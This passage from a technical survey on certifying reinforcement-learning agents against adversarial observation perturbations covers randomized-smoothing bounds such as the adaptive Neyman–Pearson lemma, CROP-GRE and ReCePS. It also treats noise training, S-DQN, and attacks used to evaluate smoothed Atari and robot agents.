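Suppose we know only that the agent succeeds with probability 0.7 when nobody attacks. If success means A or B, it has probability 0.3 under attack. If it means A, C or D, it has probability 0.8 under attack. The first case is the worst because A and B have the lowest ratios of attacked to clean probability.

The general proof is an exchange argument. It starts with the event containing the outcomes with the lowest ratios of attacked to clean probability, up to some cutoff k. Any other event with the same clean probability replaces some of these outcomes with others whose ratios are above k. Removing the original outcomes lowers the attacked probability by at most k times their clean probability, and adding the new ones raises it by at least k times theirs. The removed and added outcomes have equal clean probability, so the attacked probability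 cannot fall. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) writes this argument as a single integral and extends it to cases where the event's probability is known under several noise distributions.

The lemma doesn't require Gaussian distributions, so it also applies to an adaptive attacker, with complete records of an episode as the outcomes. When the attack is fixed, the records with the lowest ratios form a half-space, whose probability is easy to compute. Kumar and colleagues note that an adaptive attack can make this set very complicated, which makes the calculation difficult. The same bound also has to hold for every attacker.

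### Reducing every attacker to a single push

Let zₜ = δₜ + ηₜ be the total change to the observation at step t. A record of the episode lists the states, actions and observations along with z₁, …, z_H. Given the same record so far, the agent and the environment behave the same way whether zₜ came from noise alone or from noise plus an attack. Their probabilities therefore cancel in the ratio of attacked to clean density, which leaves

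exp( Σₜ ( δₜᵀzₜ − ‖δₜ‖₂²/2 ) / σ² ).

This is the ratio for classifiers summed over the steps, except that δₜ can now depend on the earlier part of the record. Because of the cancellation, the theorem applies without knowledge of the game or the agent. Kumar and colleagues then simplify the attacker in three stages.

1. **Remove the attacker's randomness.** An attacker who makes random choices could draw all the random numbers before the episode. The chance of success is then an average over these draws, and at least one draw gives a chance no higher than the average. An attacker who always uses that draw is deterministic and at least as strong. If a coin toss decides between an attack that leaves a 70% chance of success and one that leaves 80%, always choosing the first is better than tossing the coin.

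2. **Spend the whole budget.** If the attacker has some budget left at the last step, lengthen the last push until the total is exactly B. Given everything that happened before, only the last noise vector is still random, and the most fragile event is a half-space in that vector. A longer push in the same direction moves the noise further out of this half-space, so the worst-case probability cannot rise.

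3. **Move the budget to the first step.** Working backwards from the end of the episode, merge the pushes at the last two steps into one push at the earlier step, and repeat until only the first step has a push. Point that push along the first coordinate of the observation. None of these changes affects the worst-case probability.

Adaptivity disappears in the third stage. In a two-step episode with a total budget of 5, an attacker who pushes by 3 at the first step must push by 4 at the second, since 3² + 4² = 5². The attacker can still choose the direction of the second push after seeing η₁, but its length is already fixed because the attacker chose δ₁ before the agent drew η₁.

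Rotating Gaussian noise does not change its distribution. Given what happened at the first step, we can therefore rotate the second push to point along the first coordinate, and rotate the fragile event with it, without changing the worst-case probability. Neither push now depends on the noise, and together they form a fixed shift of length 5 in the long noise vector. By the same symmetry, a single push of length 5 at the first step gives the same worst-case probability.

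In a longer episode, the attacker can also decide how to divide the remaining budget among later steps. But the squared lengths of the later perturbations must still add up to what remains, so the steps can be merged in pairs from the end in the same way. Kumar and colleagues call the result the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma.

The lemma compares worst cases over all possible games. For every adaptive attacker and every game, there is a game with the same clean success probability in which pushing only the first coordinate of the first observation does at least as much damage. This push need not be a good attack in a given game. In Pong, it would change one corner pixel of one frame and almost certainly do nothing.

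### The bound

With a single push of length B along one coordinate, the most fragile event is again a half-space, and the calculation is the one for classifiers. If the single-draw agent succeeds with probability at least p when nobody attacks, then against every adaptive attacker with total budget B,

P(success under attack) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

| Success without attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
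|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

Success can be any event that the record of the episode determines, such as reaching a target return or never falling down the stairs. Estimating p only requires playing noisy episodes without an attacker. The formula does not include the observation size, the number of actions or the episode length, but length matters indirectly because an attacker with a budget of ε per step can use up to ε√H over H steps.

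The theorem also limits how likely an attacker can make a bad outcome. An event with probability p without an attack has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ) under attack. If the corridor robot ends up in a stairwell in 1% of noisy episodes, an attacker with B = σ can raise this to at most about 9%.

### Games that reach the bound

Kumar and colleagues show that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the game. They construct a one-step game in which the agent takes action a₁, which earns the target reward, if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is at most σ·Φ⁻¹(p) above the true value. Otherwise it takes a₂, which earns nothing.

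Without an attack, the agent takes a₁ with probability p. An attacker who raises the first coordinate by B lowers this probability to exactly Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ). If p = 0.95, the threshold is 1.645σ above the true value. An attack with B = σ moves the centre of the noise up by σ, which leaves the threshold only 0.645σ above it, so the agent takes a₁, and succeeds, 74% of the time.

A truly adaptive attack on the robot at the fork lowered its success rate from 95% to 74%, which is the most the bound allows and the same drop as in the one-step game. Adaptivity helps the attacker in this game, but the guarantee is no weaker than the one for fixed attacks, because that one already allowed for a loss this large.

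Both attacks concentrate the budget on a single step, which a per-step limit would prevent, but the formula with B = ε√H cannot be improved even for attackers with such a limit. Suppose a robot stands still and estimates its position by adding 100 readings from a motion sensor, each with a true value of 0. It fails if the sum exceeds 16.45σ. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10σ, so the robot succeeds 95% of the time. An attacker who adds 0.1σ to every reading shifts the sum by 10σ, which lowers the success rate to 74%.

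### Why the bound can be loose for a particular game

In their conclusion, Kumar and colleagues call their certificates the best possible "unless restrictive assumptions about the RL game are made". Most real games satisfy some assumption of this kind, but the formula uses only p, B and σ, so the certificates do not improve when one holds.

The value of p does not reflect why the agent fails. If a robot's battery dies in 5% of episodes and the robot otherwise always succeeds, whatever its sensors show, no observation attack can lower its success rate below 95%. The theorem guarantees only 36% at B = 2σ, because it must also hold for a game in which noise in one direction causes every failure.

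Sampling also loosens the bound. Kumar and colleagues added randomness to their Atari games because an agent could otherwise memorize a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen. Such an agent would be immune to observation attacks. But if it won all of 10,000 test episodes, we could conclude only that p is at least 0.9993, with 99.9% confidence, and the bound would fall to one half at B = 3.2σ.

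The guarantee is even looser for a game made up of many separate rounds. In the worst-case game, one perturbation at the start decides the whole return. In a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points, only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over between rounds, so an attacker who makes the agent lose one point must use more of the budget to make it lose another.

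Consider a simplified match of 21 independent rounds. The agent wins each with probability 0.95, and each round is like the game with one step above. With a total budget of √21·σ, or about 4.6σ, the attacker does the most damage to the average score by spending σ on every round. This lowers the chance of winning each round to 74%, so the agent still wins 15.5 rounds on average. Applied to any one round, however, the theorem guarantees a chance of only 0.2%, because the attacker might have saved the whole budget for that round. The attacker can do this in one round but not in all 21. (Bounding the distribution of the total score loses less.)

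Raising the noise level does not solve this for long matches. Defending against the same push in every round would require σ to grow with the square root of the number of rounds, but the amount of noise the agent can play under does not grow with the length of the match.

### CROP's bounds hold for adaptive attackers too

CROP's percentile bound has the same form as Kumar and colleagues' theorem. By Wu and colleagues' third theorem, the p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the p′-th percentile of the return without an attack, where

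p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ ).

To derive this from the adaptive theorem, let y be the p′-th percentile of the single-draw agent's return when nobody attacks. (Assume for simplicity that the return is at most y with probability exactly p′.) A return of at most y is the bad event. An attacker who spends at most ε at each of H steps has a total budget of at most B = ε√H, even if each change depends on everything seen so far. The probability of the bad event under attack is therefore at most

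Φ( Φ⁻¹(p′) + ε√H/σ ) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) ) = p.

A return of at most y thus has probability at most p, so the p-th percentile under attack is at least y. This bound is identical to CROP's, but its proof also covers adaptive attackers. The conclusion is an inference from the two theorems, and Wu and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers. If the inference is right, the numbers CROP-GRE produces also hold against adaptive attackers, and the limitation Wu and colleagues state applies only to their proof.

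For example, with ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 500 steps, ε√H/σ is about 2.24, so p′ for the median is about 1.3%. If we run 10,000 noisy episodes without an attacker, the median return under any adaptive attack is at least roughly the 127th lowest return from those episodes, before a small correction for sampling error.

CROP-GRE's bound on the mean return also holds against adaptive attackers. The slope of Φ is at most about 0.4, so an attack lowers the probability of reaching any given target by at most 0.4·B/σ. Integrating this loss over all targets between the lowest and highest possible return shows that the mean drops by at most 0.4·B/σ times the width of that range. CROP-GRE allows for twice this drop, so its bound is lower than it needs to be.

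## Lower bounds on the return of a whole episode

The return of a single-draw agent varies between noisy episodes. Playing enough of these episodes without an attacker lets us estimate the distribution of returns and calculate a certified return from it. Four published methods do this, and they can give very different bounds for the same agent. The method of Kumar and colleagues gives the highest valid bound on the mean return.

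One example illustrates all four. Suppose the return is always 0, 100 or 200. Without an attack, the agent gets at least 100 in 99% of noisy episodes and 200 in 90%, so its mean return is 100 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.9 = 189. The attacker has a total budget of B = σ.

### CROP-GRE: the mean and the percentiles

CROP-GRE, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, bounds the mean in the same way that CROP bounds averaged Q-values, with the range of returns in place of the range of Q-values. An attack with total budget B lowers the mean return by at most

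( J_max − J_min ) · √(2/π) · B/σ,

where J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest returns the game allows. In the example the loss is at most 200 × 0.80, or about 160, which leaves a certified mean of 29. Halving the constant, as the previous section justified, raises the bound to 109.

Both versions ignore how the returns are distributed. If the rules allowed scores of up to 1,000, the possible loss would be five times as large, even for an agent that never scored more than 200. Wu and colleagues call this bound loose for that reason and focus on percentiles.

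The percentile bound from the previous section replaces the p-th percentile with a lower one, p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ ). With ε = 0.01, H = 250 steps and σ = 0.1, ε√H/σ is 1.58, so the median return under attack is at least the 5.7th percentile of the noisy returns without an attack. In a sample of 10,000 episodes, that is the 569th lowest return. CROP-GRE uses about the 530th lowest instead, to allow for sampling error at 95% confidence.

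In the example with B = σ, p′ for the median is 15.9%. Only 10% of noisy episodes end below 200, so the median under attack is still 200. The mean could still be much lower, because up to 39% of attacked episodes could end below 200. Someone who worries about bad episodes should therefore choose a lower percentile than the median, but the resulting bound can be weak. With ε = 0.01, H = 250 and σ = 0.1, the 5th percentile under attack is only guaranteed to be at least the 0.06th percentile without an attack, which is roughly the sixth lowest of 10,000 returns.

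The number of sampled episodes also limits the attacks that CROP-GRE can certify. If p′ is so small that the sample may well contain no return below the p′ percentile, even the lowest sampled return is not a safe bound. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, CROP-GRE can bound the median return only for attacks up to ε√H = 3.43σ.

### The bound from the distribution of returns

Kumar and colleagues apply their theorem to every target return at once. If returns J are never negative, the mean is the area under the curve of P(J > x), so

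mean return under attack ≥ ∫₀^∞ Φ( Φ⁻¹( P(J > x) ) − B/σ ) dx,

where P(J > x) is the probability without an attack. (For negative returns, one subtracts a second integral.) In the example, the probability of at least 100 falls from 0.99 to no less than 0.908, and the probability of 200 from 0.9 to no less than 0.611. The certified mean is 100 × 0.908 + 100 × 0.611, or about 152.

No method can prove a higher lower bound from the distribution of returns alone. Consider a one-step game that pays 200 if the noise in the first coordinate is below 1.28σ, 100 if it lies between 1.28σ and 2.33σ, and 0 otherwise. The returns have the same distribution as in the example, and an attacker who raises the first coordinate by σ lowers the mean to 152, which matches the bound.

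When the noisy returns are roughly normal with standard deviation s, the integral simplifies, and the certified mean is the clean mean minus s·B/σ. The loss depends on how much the returns vary, not on the range the game allows. In the example, s is 34, close to the actual loss of 37.

The true probabilities are unknown, so Kumar and colleagues estimate them from m noisy episodes. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees with confidence 1 − α that every estimated probability lies within √( ln(2/α) / (2m) ) of the true one. For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.0136. Subtracting it from both probabilities in the example lowers the certified mean from 152 to 142. The margin lowers the certified mean most when the probabilities are near 1, where a Clopper–Pearson bound is much tighter. Using a Clopper–Pearson bound at 97.5% confidence for each of the two probabilities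 gives a certified mean of 149.

### ReCePS: the worst case as a convex optimization

Mu and colleagues look for the lowest mean directly. Let p be the probability distribution over noisy episodes without an attack and q the distribution under attack. An f-divergence measures how far q is from p:

D(q‖p) = E_p[ f(q/p) ],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The method, called ReCePS, has three steps.

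1. Find a threshold d such that D(q‖p) ≤ d for every attack within the budget.
2. Minimize the mean return over all distributions q that satisfy this limit. They include some that no attacker could cause, so the minimum may be too low but not too high.
3. Replace this search over distributions by its dual, a maximization over just two numbers, ν > 0 and η:

max { η − ν·d − ν · E_p[ f*( (η − J)/ν ) ] }, where f*(y) = max over x ≥ 0 of ( x·y − f(x) ).

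The expectation in the dual involves only episodes without an attack, so one can estimate it by running such episodes. Every permitted choice of ν and η gives a valid lower bound. Mu and colleagues therefore use 1,000 episodes to choose the values that give the highest estimated bound, then 10,000 fresh episodes to compute the final bound, with a margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality.

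For ℓ2 attacks they use the hockey-stick divergence, with f(x) = max(x − λ, 0) − max(1 − λ, 0). For λ ≥ 1 it has a simple meaning: the attacker may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to λ and can shift a further probability d to the worst outcome. For Gaussian noise,

d = Φ( B/(2σ) − σ·ln λ/B ) − λ · Φ( −B/(2σ) − σ·ln λ/B ).

At B = σ and λ = 3, d is 0.11. In the example, the attacker can raise the probability of a return of 0 from 0.01 to 0.14, which is three times 0.01 plus d, and triple the probability of a return of 100 from 0.09 to 0.27. The remaining probability of a return of 200 is 0.59, so the certified mean is 145. This is the highest certified mean that any single λ gives. Allowing for sampling error with 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence would reduce it to about 137.

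The table gives the bounds for several budgets, assuming exact probabilities. A bound of 0 carries no information, because returns in the example cannot be negative.

| Bound | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, CROP-GRE | 109 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, CROP-GRE with half the constant | 149 | 109 | 29 | 0 |
| Mean, ReCePS with the best λ | 173 | 145 | 69 | 25 |
| Mean, from the distribution | 175 | 152 | 86 | 29 |
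| Median, CROP-GRE | 200 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Mu and colleagues argue, using Jensen's inequality, that their bound is always at least as high as that of Kumar and colleagues. This cannot be right when the distribution of returns is known exactly, because the one-step game reaches the distribution bound, so any higher bound would be false for that game. The ReCePS bound is lower because it uses the limit on q for only one value of λ. Imposing the limits for all values of λ together would give 152.

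The ReCePS derivation treats the whole attack as a change to the first observation. Li and colleagues, who build on ReCePS, state this as an assumption and argue that an early change affects everything that follows. For ℓ2 attacks the assumption is unnecessary, because the threshold d follows from the adaptive theorem without it.

### Other norms and attacks on actions

An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates over the episode. For this case, Mu and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event. It equals the hockey-stick divergence with λ = 1. Li and colleagues prove the correct threshold, 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1, where B is now the ℓ1 budget. The formula in the ReCePS paper, 2Φ( B/(2σ²) − 1 ), is probably a misprint, because it gives 0.32 instead of 0 for an attack of size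 0.

With B = σ the threshold is 0.38. An attacker could then turn 38% of the episodes from a return of 200 into a return of 0, so the mean certified by total variation in the example is 112. The ℓ2 norm of a change is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, so the distribution bound also covers every ℓ1 attack of the same size. It guarantees a mean of 152, so total variation brings no benefit here.

Li and colleagues state their method for any ℓp norm with finite p ≥ 1 but give thresholds only for ℓ1 and ℓ2. For p above 2, the assumption that the attacker changes only the first observation would matter, because spreading an attack over more steps can increase its ℓ2 norm. For example, under the same ℓ4 budget, an attack spread evenly over 256 steps can have four times the ℓ2 norm of an attack on one step.

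ReCePS also covers attackers who change the agent's actions but not its observations. The attacker's budget is then the number of changed actions, an ℓ0 norm. The defence is also random, with the agent taking an action other than its preferred one with probability e at each step.

An example with two actions, where the random switch comes after the attacker's change, shows how this helps. With e = 0.1, changing one action turns a 90 to 10 split between the actions into 10 to 90, so a success probability of 0.95 can fall to 0.55. With e = 0.3, the same probability can fall only to 0.88, but the agent takes the wrong action 30% of the time even when nobody attacks. For longer episodes, Mu and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which adds up over the changed actions. On Cartpole, more random switching made the agent more robust to such attacks.

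### What the experiments certified

Wu and colleagues found that the returns under a PGD attack were much closer to CROP-GRE's median bounds than to its mean bounds. RadialRL had the highest bounds on Freeway, and the two SA-MDP agents had the highest on Pong. On Freeway, more noise steadily improved the bounds of these three agents but barely improved those of the agents trained with standard training, GaussAug or AdvTrain. The ranking is similar for single decisions, although the smoothed agents differ.

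Kumar and colleagues trained their own agents with noise and certified lower bounds on the mean return in four tasks. They computed each bound from 10,000 episodes, at 95% confidence.

| Task | Base agent | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | DQN, five frames of four numbers | One point per step, up to 200 |
| Pong, one round | DQN, four greyscale frames | 1 if the agent scores the first goal, otherwise 0 |
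| Freeway, hard mode | DQN, four greyscale frames | Road crossings in 250 steps |
| Mountain Car | DDPG, five frames of two numbers | 1 if the car reaches its goal within 999 steps, otherwise 0 |

On Pong and Mountain Car the mean return is the probability of success, so the theorem applies directly. On Cartpole, the bound on the mean return is the sum of 200 lower bounds, one on the probability of a reward at each step. The pole is still up at step t exactly when the return is at least t, so this is equivalent to the distribution bound with a separate Clopper–Pearson bound for each target return. If an event occurs in all 10,000 episodes, the Clopper–Pearson bound guarantees it a probability of at least one half for attacks up to about 3.1σ, compared with 2.2σ for the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin.

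They compared the certificates with an attack on undefended agents that saves its budget for important moments. The attacker looks for actions whose Q-value is well below that of the best action, then uses PGD to find a change to the observation that makes the agent take one of them. The search stops as soon as the agent's choice switches, and the attacker keeps the rest of the budget. If the attacker can't induce any such action, it leaves the observation unchanged.

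On Cartpole and one-round Pong, the certified lower bound on the smoothed agent's mean return was higher than the undefended agent's mean return under this attack. Apart from sampling error, this proves that the smoothed agent has the better worst case, because the undefended agent's worst-case mean is no higher than its mean under this attack. Kumar and colleagues do not claim this for Freeway or Mountain Car.

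The undefended Cartpole agent was much easier to attack when it received five frames instead of one. A single frame already contains the full state, and the extra inputs (20 numbers instead of 4) may have made the network more complex and so more vulnerable. In both cases, the smoothed agent's certified lower bounds were higher than the undefended agent's returns under attack.

They also attacked the smoothed agents, averaging the network's outputs over 128 noise samples to choose each change to the observation. The returns stayed well above the certified lower bounds. The attack may have been weak, because it targeted the average response while the agent acted on one noisy observation that the attacker could not predict.

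These bounds take little computation compared with CROP-LoRE's tree search. At the reported speeds, 10,000 episodes take about half an hour on Cartpole and a little under four hours on Freeway, with one graphics card. The result also covers random starting conditions.

Mu and colleagues tested ReCePS on the same tasks except Pong, at 99% confidence. As one would expect, it gave higher bounds than CROP-GRE's mean bound. It also gave higher bounds than the method of Kumar and colleagues as the budget grew, especially on Freeway, though the difference shrank with more noise. ReCePS took 0.016 seconds per budget on Cartpole, compared with 0.039 for Kumar and colleagues' method, and both took 0.03 seconds on Freeway.

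The distribution bound is the best possible, so the higher bounds need an explanation. They may come from how the algorithm handles a constraint in the optimization for λ ≥ 1, which requires that η − ν not exceed the lowest return that can occur. The published algorithm solves the problem on sampled returns. If it enforces the constraint only for those returns, the bound can be too high. For example, if a Cartpole agent balanced the pole for all 200 steps in every sampled episode, the optimization would certify a return of 200 for any budget, but a valid bound has to fall towards 0 as the budget grows.

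This would also explain why the lead shrinks, because more noise produces some low returns in the sample. Mu and colleagues instead suggest that more variable returns make the estimate less accurate. Rerunning the comparison with the game's true minimum return would show which explanation is right.

### Why the certificate failed on a full game of Pong

In a full game of Pong, the score that Kumar and colleagues certified was no longer higher than the score of an undefended agent under attack. They attribute this to the problem with long matches described in the previous section, which is that the rounds are only loosely linked and the agent can't tolerate noise that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

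The match of 21 independent rounds from the previous section suggests that sampling is an even bigger problem. In that match, an attacker with a budget of √21·σ could cut the agent's average from about 20 wins to 15.5. If we knew the exact distribution of the number of wins, the distribution bound would guarantee an average of 13.2. Fixed noise is enough for this guarantee because the number of wins varies little from match to match.

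But the figure of 13.2 depends on very rare outcomes, such as losing more than eight rounds, which happens in about 3 of 10 million matches. With 10,000 matches and a margin of 0.0136, we can't prove that any bad outcome is rarer than 1.4%, so the certified average falls to about 0.15 wins. Even with 10 million matches and Clopper–Pearson bounds, it would rise only to 8 or 9 wins. At four seconds per match, roughly the speed reported for full Pong games, running that many would take well over a year on one graphics card.

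Real Pong is not a series of independent rounds, so this calculation doesn't show how much of the published failure came from sampling. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of episodes would show it.

### Certifying a risk-averse objective

A mean return can hide occasional disasters. Li and colleagues therefore certify the exponential utility of the return,

U = (1/β) · ln E[ exp(β·J) ], with β < 0.

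For small β, U is approximately the mean return plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalizes variable returns more heavily. As β approaches 0, U approaches the mean.

Their method applies ReCePS to −exp(β·J) instead of J. The distribution bound could also give a lower bound on U, without any optimization, because U rises whenever higher returns become more likely. With the example's returns measured in hundreds and β = −0.6, U is 1.85 without an attack. Under attack, the probabilities are at least 0.908 and 0.611, so U is at least 1.37, while the mean is at least 1.52.

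Li and colleagues also asked whether risk-averse training makes an agent easier to certify. They trained agents with different values of β and certified each one for its mean return and for several risk-averse objectives. On Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad, the certified return rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. Risk-averse agents generally had higher bounds than an agent trained for the mean, even when the certificate was for the mean. Results on Cartpole were similar.

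A machine-replacement task suggests why. A machine passes through ten levels of wear. The agent can repair it for 2 at any level before the last, where it must pay 5. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse agent sets that threshold lower. An attacker then has to shift the wear reading further to hide a machine that is close to failure. With too much risk aversion, the agent repairs machines that are still in good condition, and the cost outweighs the extra safety. On this task, too, the bounds fell at a training β of −0.8.

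The pattern is plausible, but the individual bounds need checking. Li and colleagues describe one policy for each value of β, so the drop at β = −0.8 on any one task could come from an unlucky training run. They also report the largest gains at large budgets, where little can be certified. On Lunar Lander, they used σ = 0.05 and budgets up to 1, or 20 times the noise level. Even at a budget of 0.3, the total variation threshold is 0.997, so a valid ℓ1 bound has to be close to the lowest possible return for every agent.

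For ℓ2 attacks, their printed hockey-stick threshold is ln λ/(2B), but it should be σ·ln λ/B. The two agree only when σ = 0.5, the noise level of the machine task. With σ = 0.05, B = σ and λ = 3, the printed formula gives a divergence of practically 0 instead of 0.11. If the code also uses the printed formula, the ℓ2 bounds for Lunar Lander and Cartpole are too high.

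## What the noise costs and how training recovers it

The noise that makes a certificate possible also obscures the agent's observations. An agent trained without noise can lose its entire clean return under smoothing. Training with the noise recovers most of the lost return in several games and simulated robot tasks, up to a noise level that depends on the task.

### Why more noise can shrink the radius

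Wu and colleagues explain that a larger σ makes averaged Q-values change more slowly under attack but also narrows the gap between the two best actions. The radius depends on both, and the same trade-off applies to votes.

For example, a gripper might need to close when an object is within 1 cm of its centre and wait otherwise. The base agent applies this rule to the reading from a position sensor. The object is exactly at the centre, so closing is correct. The table shows how the vote changes with the noise level. The last column allows for sampling error at 99.9% confidence.

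| σ (cm) | Votes for closing | Exact radius (cm) | Radius from 10,000 votes (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 68% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | None | None |

With little noise, the number of samples limits the radius, because even a unanimous vote certifies only 3.2σ. With a lot of noise, many readings fall outside the window. At σ = 1.5 cm, waiting wins the vote, so the gripper fails even without an attack. The best noise level lies in between and depends on how finely the agent must distinguish observations to do the task.

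A gripper that acts on one noisy reading starts to fail at a lower noise level than one that uses the vote. At σ = 0.5 cm, the vote is still reliably correct, but the single-reading gripper fails to close 5% of the time.

### Smoothing a finished agent

The easiest approach is to take a trained agent and add noise only when it acts. Sun and colleagues did this with DQN agents from four training methods. The table gives the clean returns for two of these methods, averaged over five episodes. The last column is for S-DQN, which puts a trained denoiser in front of the same Q-network. The noise level was 0.1 in Pong and Freeway and 0.05 in RoadRunner, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

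| Game | Base agent | Unsmoothed | Smoothed after training | S-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | −20.8 | 20.4 |
| Pong | RadialRL | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | Ordinary DQN | 34.0 | 22.2 | 34.0 |
| Freeway | RadialRL | 32.6 | 22.2 | 33.0 |
| RoadRunner | Ordinary DQN | 48,320 | 29,640 | 47,480 |
| RoadRunner | RadialRL | 39,620 | 13,420 | 39,380 |

In Pong, smoothing made near-perfect agents lose almost every point. In Freeway, all four smoothed agents scored 22.2, with the same spread between episodes. The three that had gone through robust training scored between 21 and 23 under every attack, but they may have appeared robust only because they had stopped responding to the picture.

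The Pong result exaggerates the damage at sensible noise levels, because its σ of 0.1 is at least three times the 0.01 to 0.03 that Wu and colleagues recommend for that game. The Freeway results are harder to reconcile, because Wu and colleagues found that RadialRL kept its return at noise levels far above 0.1. The two groups may have used different networks or prepared the frames differently.

### Training with noise

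A natural remedy is to show the agent noisy observations while it learns. For a DQN, the training loss becomes

( Q(s + η, a) − [ R(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′ + η′, a′) ] )²,

where η and η′ are separate noise samples and Q* is a copy of the network that supplies the learning target. The network then learns to pick actions from whatever the noise leaves visible. Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with noise for this reason.

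Sun and colleagues say that earlier smoothed agents had noise added only in testing, but their main comparison includes no DQN trained on noisy frames. The closest agent they test is S-DQN without the denoiser, which scored −21 on Pong, 0 on Freeway and 960 on RoadRunner. The training may have been too short for these low scores to count against plain noise training. S-DQN trains for 300,000 frames, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their Atari agents on noise of 0.05 and 0.1 for 10 million steps.

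### S-DQN: a denoiser in front of the Q-network

S-DQN starts from a trained Q-network, keeps it fixed, and trains only the denoiser D. The agent acts on noisy frames but stores the clean ones. Training later adds fresh noise to a stored frame s to compute two losses.

The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between D(s + η) and s, so it rewards the denoiser for restoring the picture. The temporal-difference loss compares the value of the denoised frame with the usual learning target:

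r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q( D(s + η), a ).

The target uses the clean next frame s′, so noise doesn't corrupt it. The loss grows with the square of the difference between the predicted value and the target when that difference is small, and linearly when it is large, which limits the effect of outliers. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses.

The second loss matters because a denoised frame can have a low average error and still lack the one detail the agent needs. If Pong's ball covers four pixels of an 84 × 84 frame, erasing it adds at most 4/7,056, or about 0.0006, to the mean squared error, while noise with σ = 0.1 contributes 0.01. A denoiser that removed both the noise and the ball would therefore have a low reconstruction error, but the Q-values would be wrong.

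On the hardware that Sun and colleagues used, training S-DQN took about 12 hours, compared with 17 for RadialRL and 40 for the SA-MDP agent. However, S-DQN also needs a pretrained Q-network, and the 12 hours don't include training it.

The trade-off reappears at higher noise levels. The next table gives S-DQN's clean return and its return under an attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.03, with an ordinary DQN as the base agent.

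| σ | Pong: clean / attacked | Freeway: clean / attacked | RoadRunner: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.0 / −20.8 | 34.0 / 0 | 45,180 / 0 |
| 0.05 | 21.0 / 18.6 | 33.6 / 6.8 | 47,480 / 0 |
| 0.10 | 20.4 / 20.2 | 34.0 / 28.0 | 39,200 / 620 |
| 0.15 | 18.8 / 17.6 | 26.4 / 25.2 | 16,860 / 4,680 |

In Pong and Freeway, an intermediate noise setting of 0.1 leaves the clean return nearly intact, and the agent resists this attack. RoadRunner has no such setting, because noise strong enough to give even slight protection cuts the clean return by almost two thirds.

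Sun and colleagues also certified the return of a single-draw version of each agent, using 1,000 noisy episodes and the percentile bound from the previous section. With a per-step ℓ2 budget of 0.005 over 2,500 steps, the certified return on Pong was 14 for S-DQN with an ordinary base, 18 with a RadialRL base, and −21 for agents smoothed after training. The reported values are consistent with a bound on the median, so they don't rule out frequent heavy defeats. The attack is also tiny, since a change of 0.005 is about one brightness level in a single pixel.

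The RoadRunner bounds at this budget are unreliable. With σ = 0.05, the total budget is 5σ, so bounding the median requires a percentile of about 2 in 10 million, which 1,000 episodes are too few to estimate. The printed bounds for the three S-DQN agents, between 14,001 and 19,100, are probably just the lowest returns in each sample. At 95% confidence, 1,000 episodes can bound the median only for budgets up to about 2.7σ.

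### An attack that allows for the noise

Ordinary PGD follows the gradient at the original observation, but a smoothed agent acts on noisy copies, where the direction that is most harmful at the original may have little effect. Sun and colleagues' attack, S-PGD, therefore adds a fresh noise sample at every PGD step, passes the result through the denoiser and the Q-network, and moves in the direction that makes the smoothed agent's preferred action less likely. The random samples partly cancel over many steps, so the attack approximately follows the gradient of the average response. S-PGD takes less compute than Kumar and colleagues' attack, which averages many samples at each step, but its gradient is noisier.

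They modified PA-AD, the attack from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, in the same way. The table gives the returns of S-DQN with an ordinary base when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.05.

| Game | No attack | PGD | S-PGD | PA-AD | PA-AD with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

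Testing the Freeway agent with PGD alone would have made it look almost immune. Wu and colleagues also used ordinary PGD, so an attack that accounts for the noise might close some of the gaps between their certified and attacked returns.

S-DQN did best with RadialRL as its base. Under S-PGD with changes of 0.05 per pixel, it scored 20.8 on Pong, 32.0 on Freeway and 13,020 on RoadRunner. Under ordinary PGD of the same size, the unsmoothed RadialRL agent scored −21, 21.0 and 620. The modified PA-AD attack lowered the S-DQN agent's Pong score further, to 14.0, so the S-PGD score there was not the worst case.

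No certificate covers attacks of this size, so a stronger attack may still succeed. A change of 0.05 in every pixel of a single 84 × 84 frame has an ℓ2 norm of 4.2, about 40 times this agent's certified radius of 0.10 on Pong.

### S-PPO: learning with the smoothed policy

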